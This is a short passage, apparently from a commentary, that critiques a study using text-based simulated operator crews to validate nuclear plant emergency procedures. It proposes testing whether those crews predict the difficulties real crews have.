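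The weakest measure, the share of procedural decisions that were wrong, is also the most important one for validating procedures. It ranged from 0 to 100 per cent for both accidents, and every failed run failed on that measure alone. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring and argue that the simulated behaviour is more faithful than the pass rates suggest. They may be right, but a method that can't reliably measure whether a crew followed a procedure isn't ready to validate one. The agents also work entirely in text, so they would never discover that a gauge is behind the operator.

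A fairer test would be whether simulated crews can predict real crews' difficulties. Before its next validation, a plant could run simulated crews through the same scenarios, with their settings fixed in advance, and record which steps give them trouble. It could then check whether real crews struggle with the same steps, as the Halden study did with human analysts' predictions. Until simulated crews pass this test, they are best used on drafts. If three simulated operators disagree about what a sentence means, the writer can fix it before taking up a real crew's time, though a real crew still has to try the step even if all three agree.
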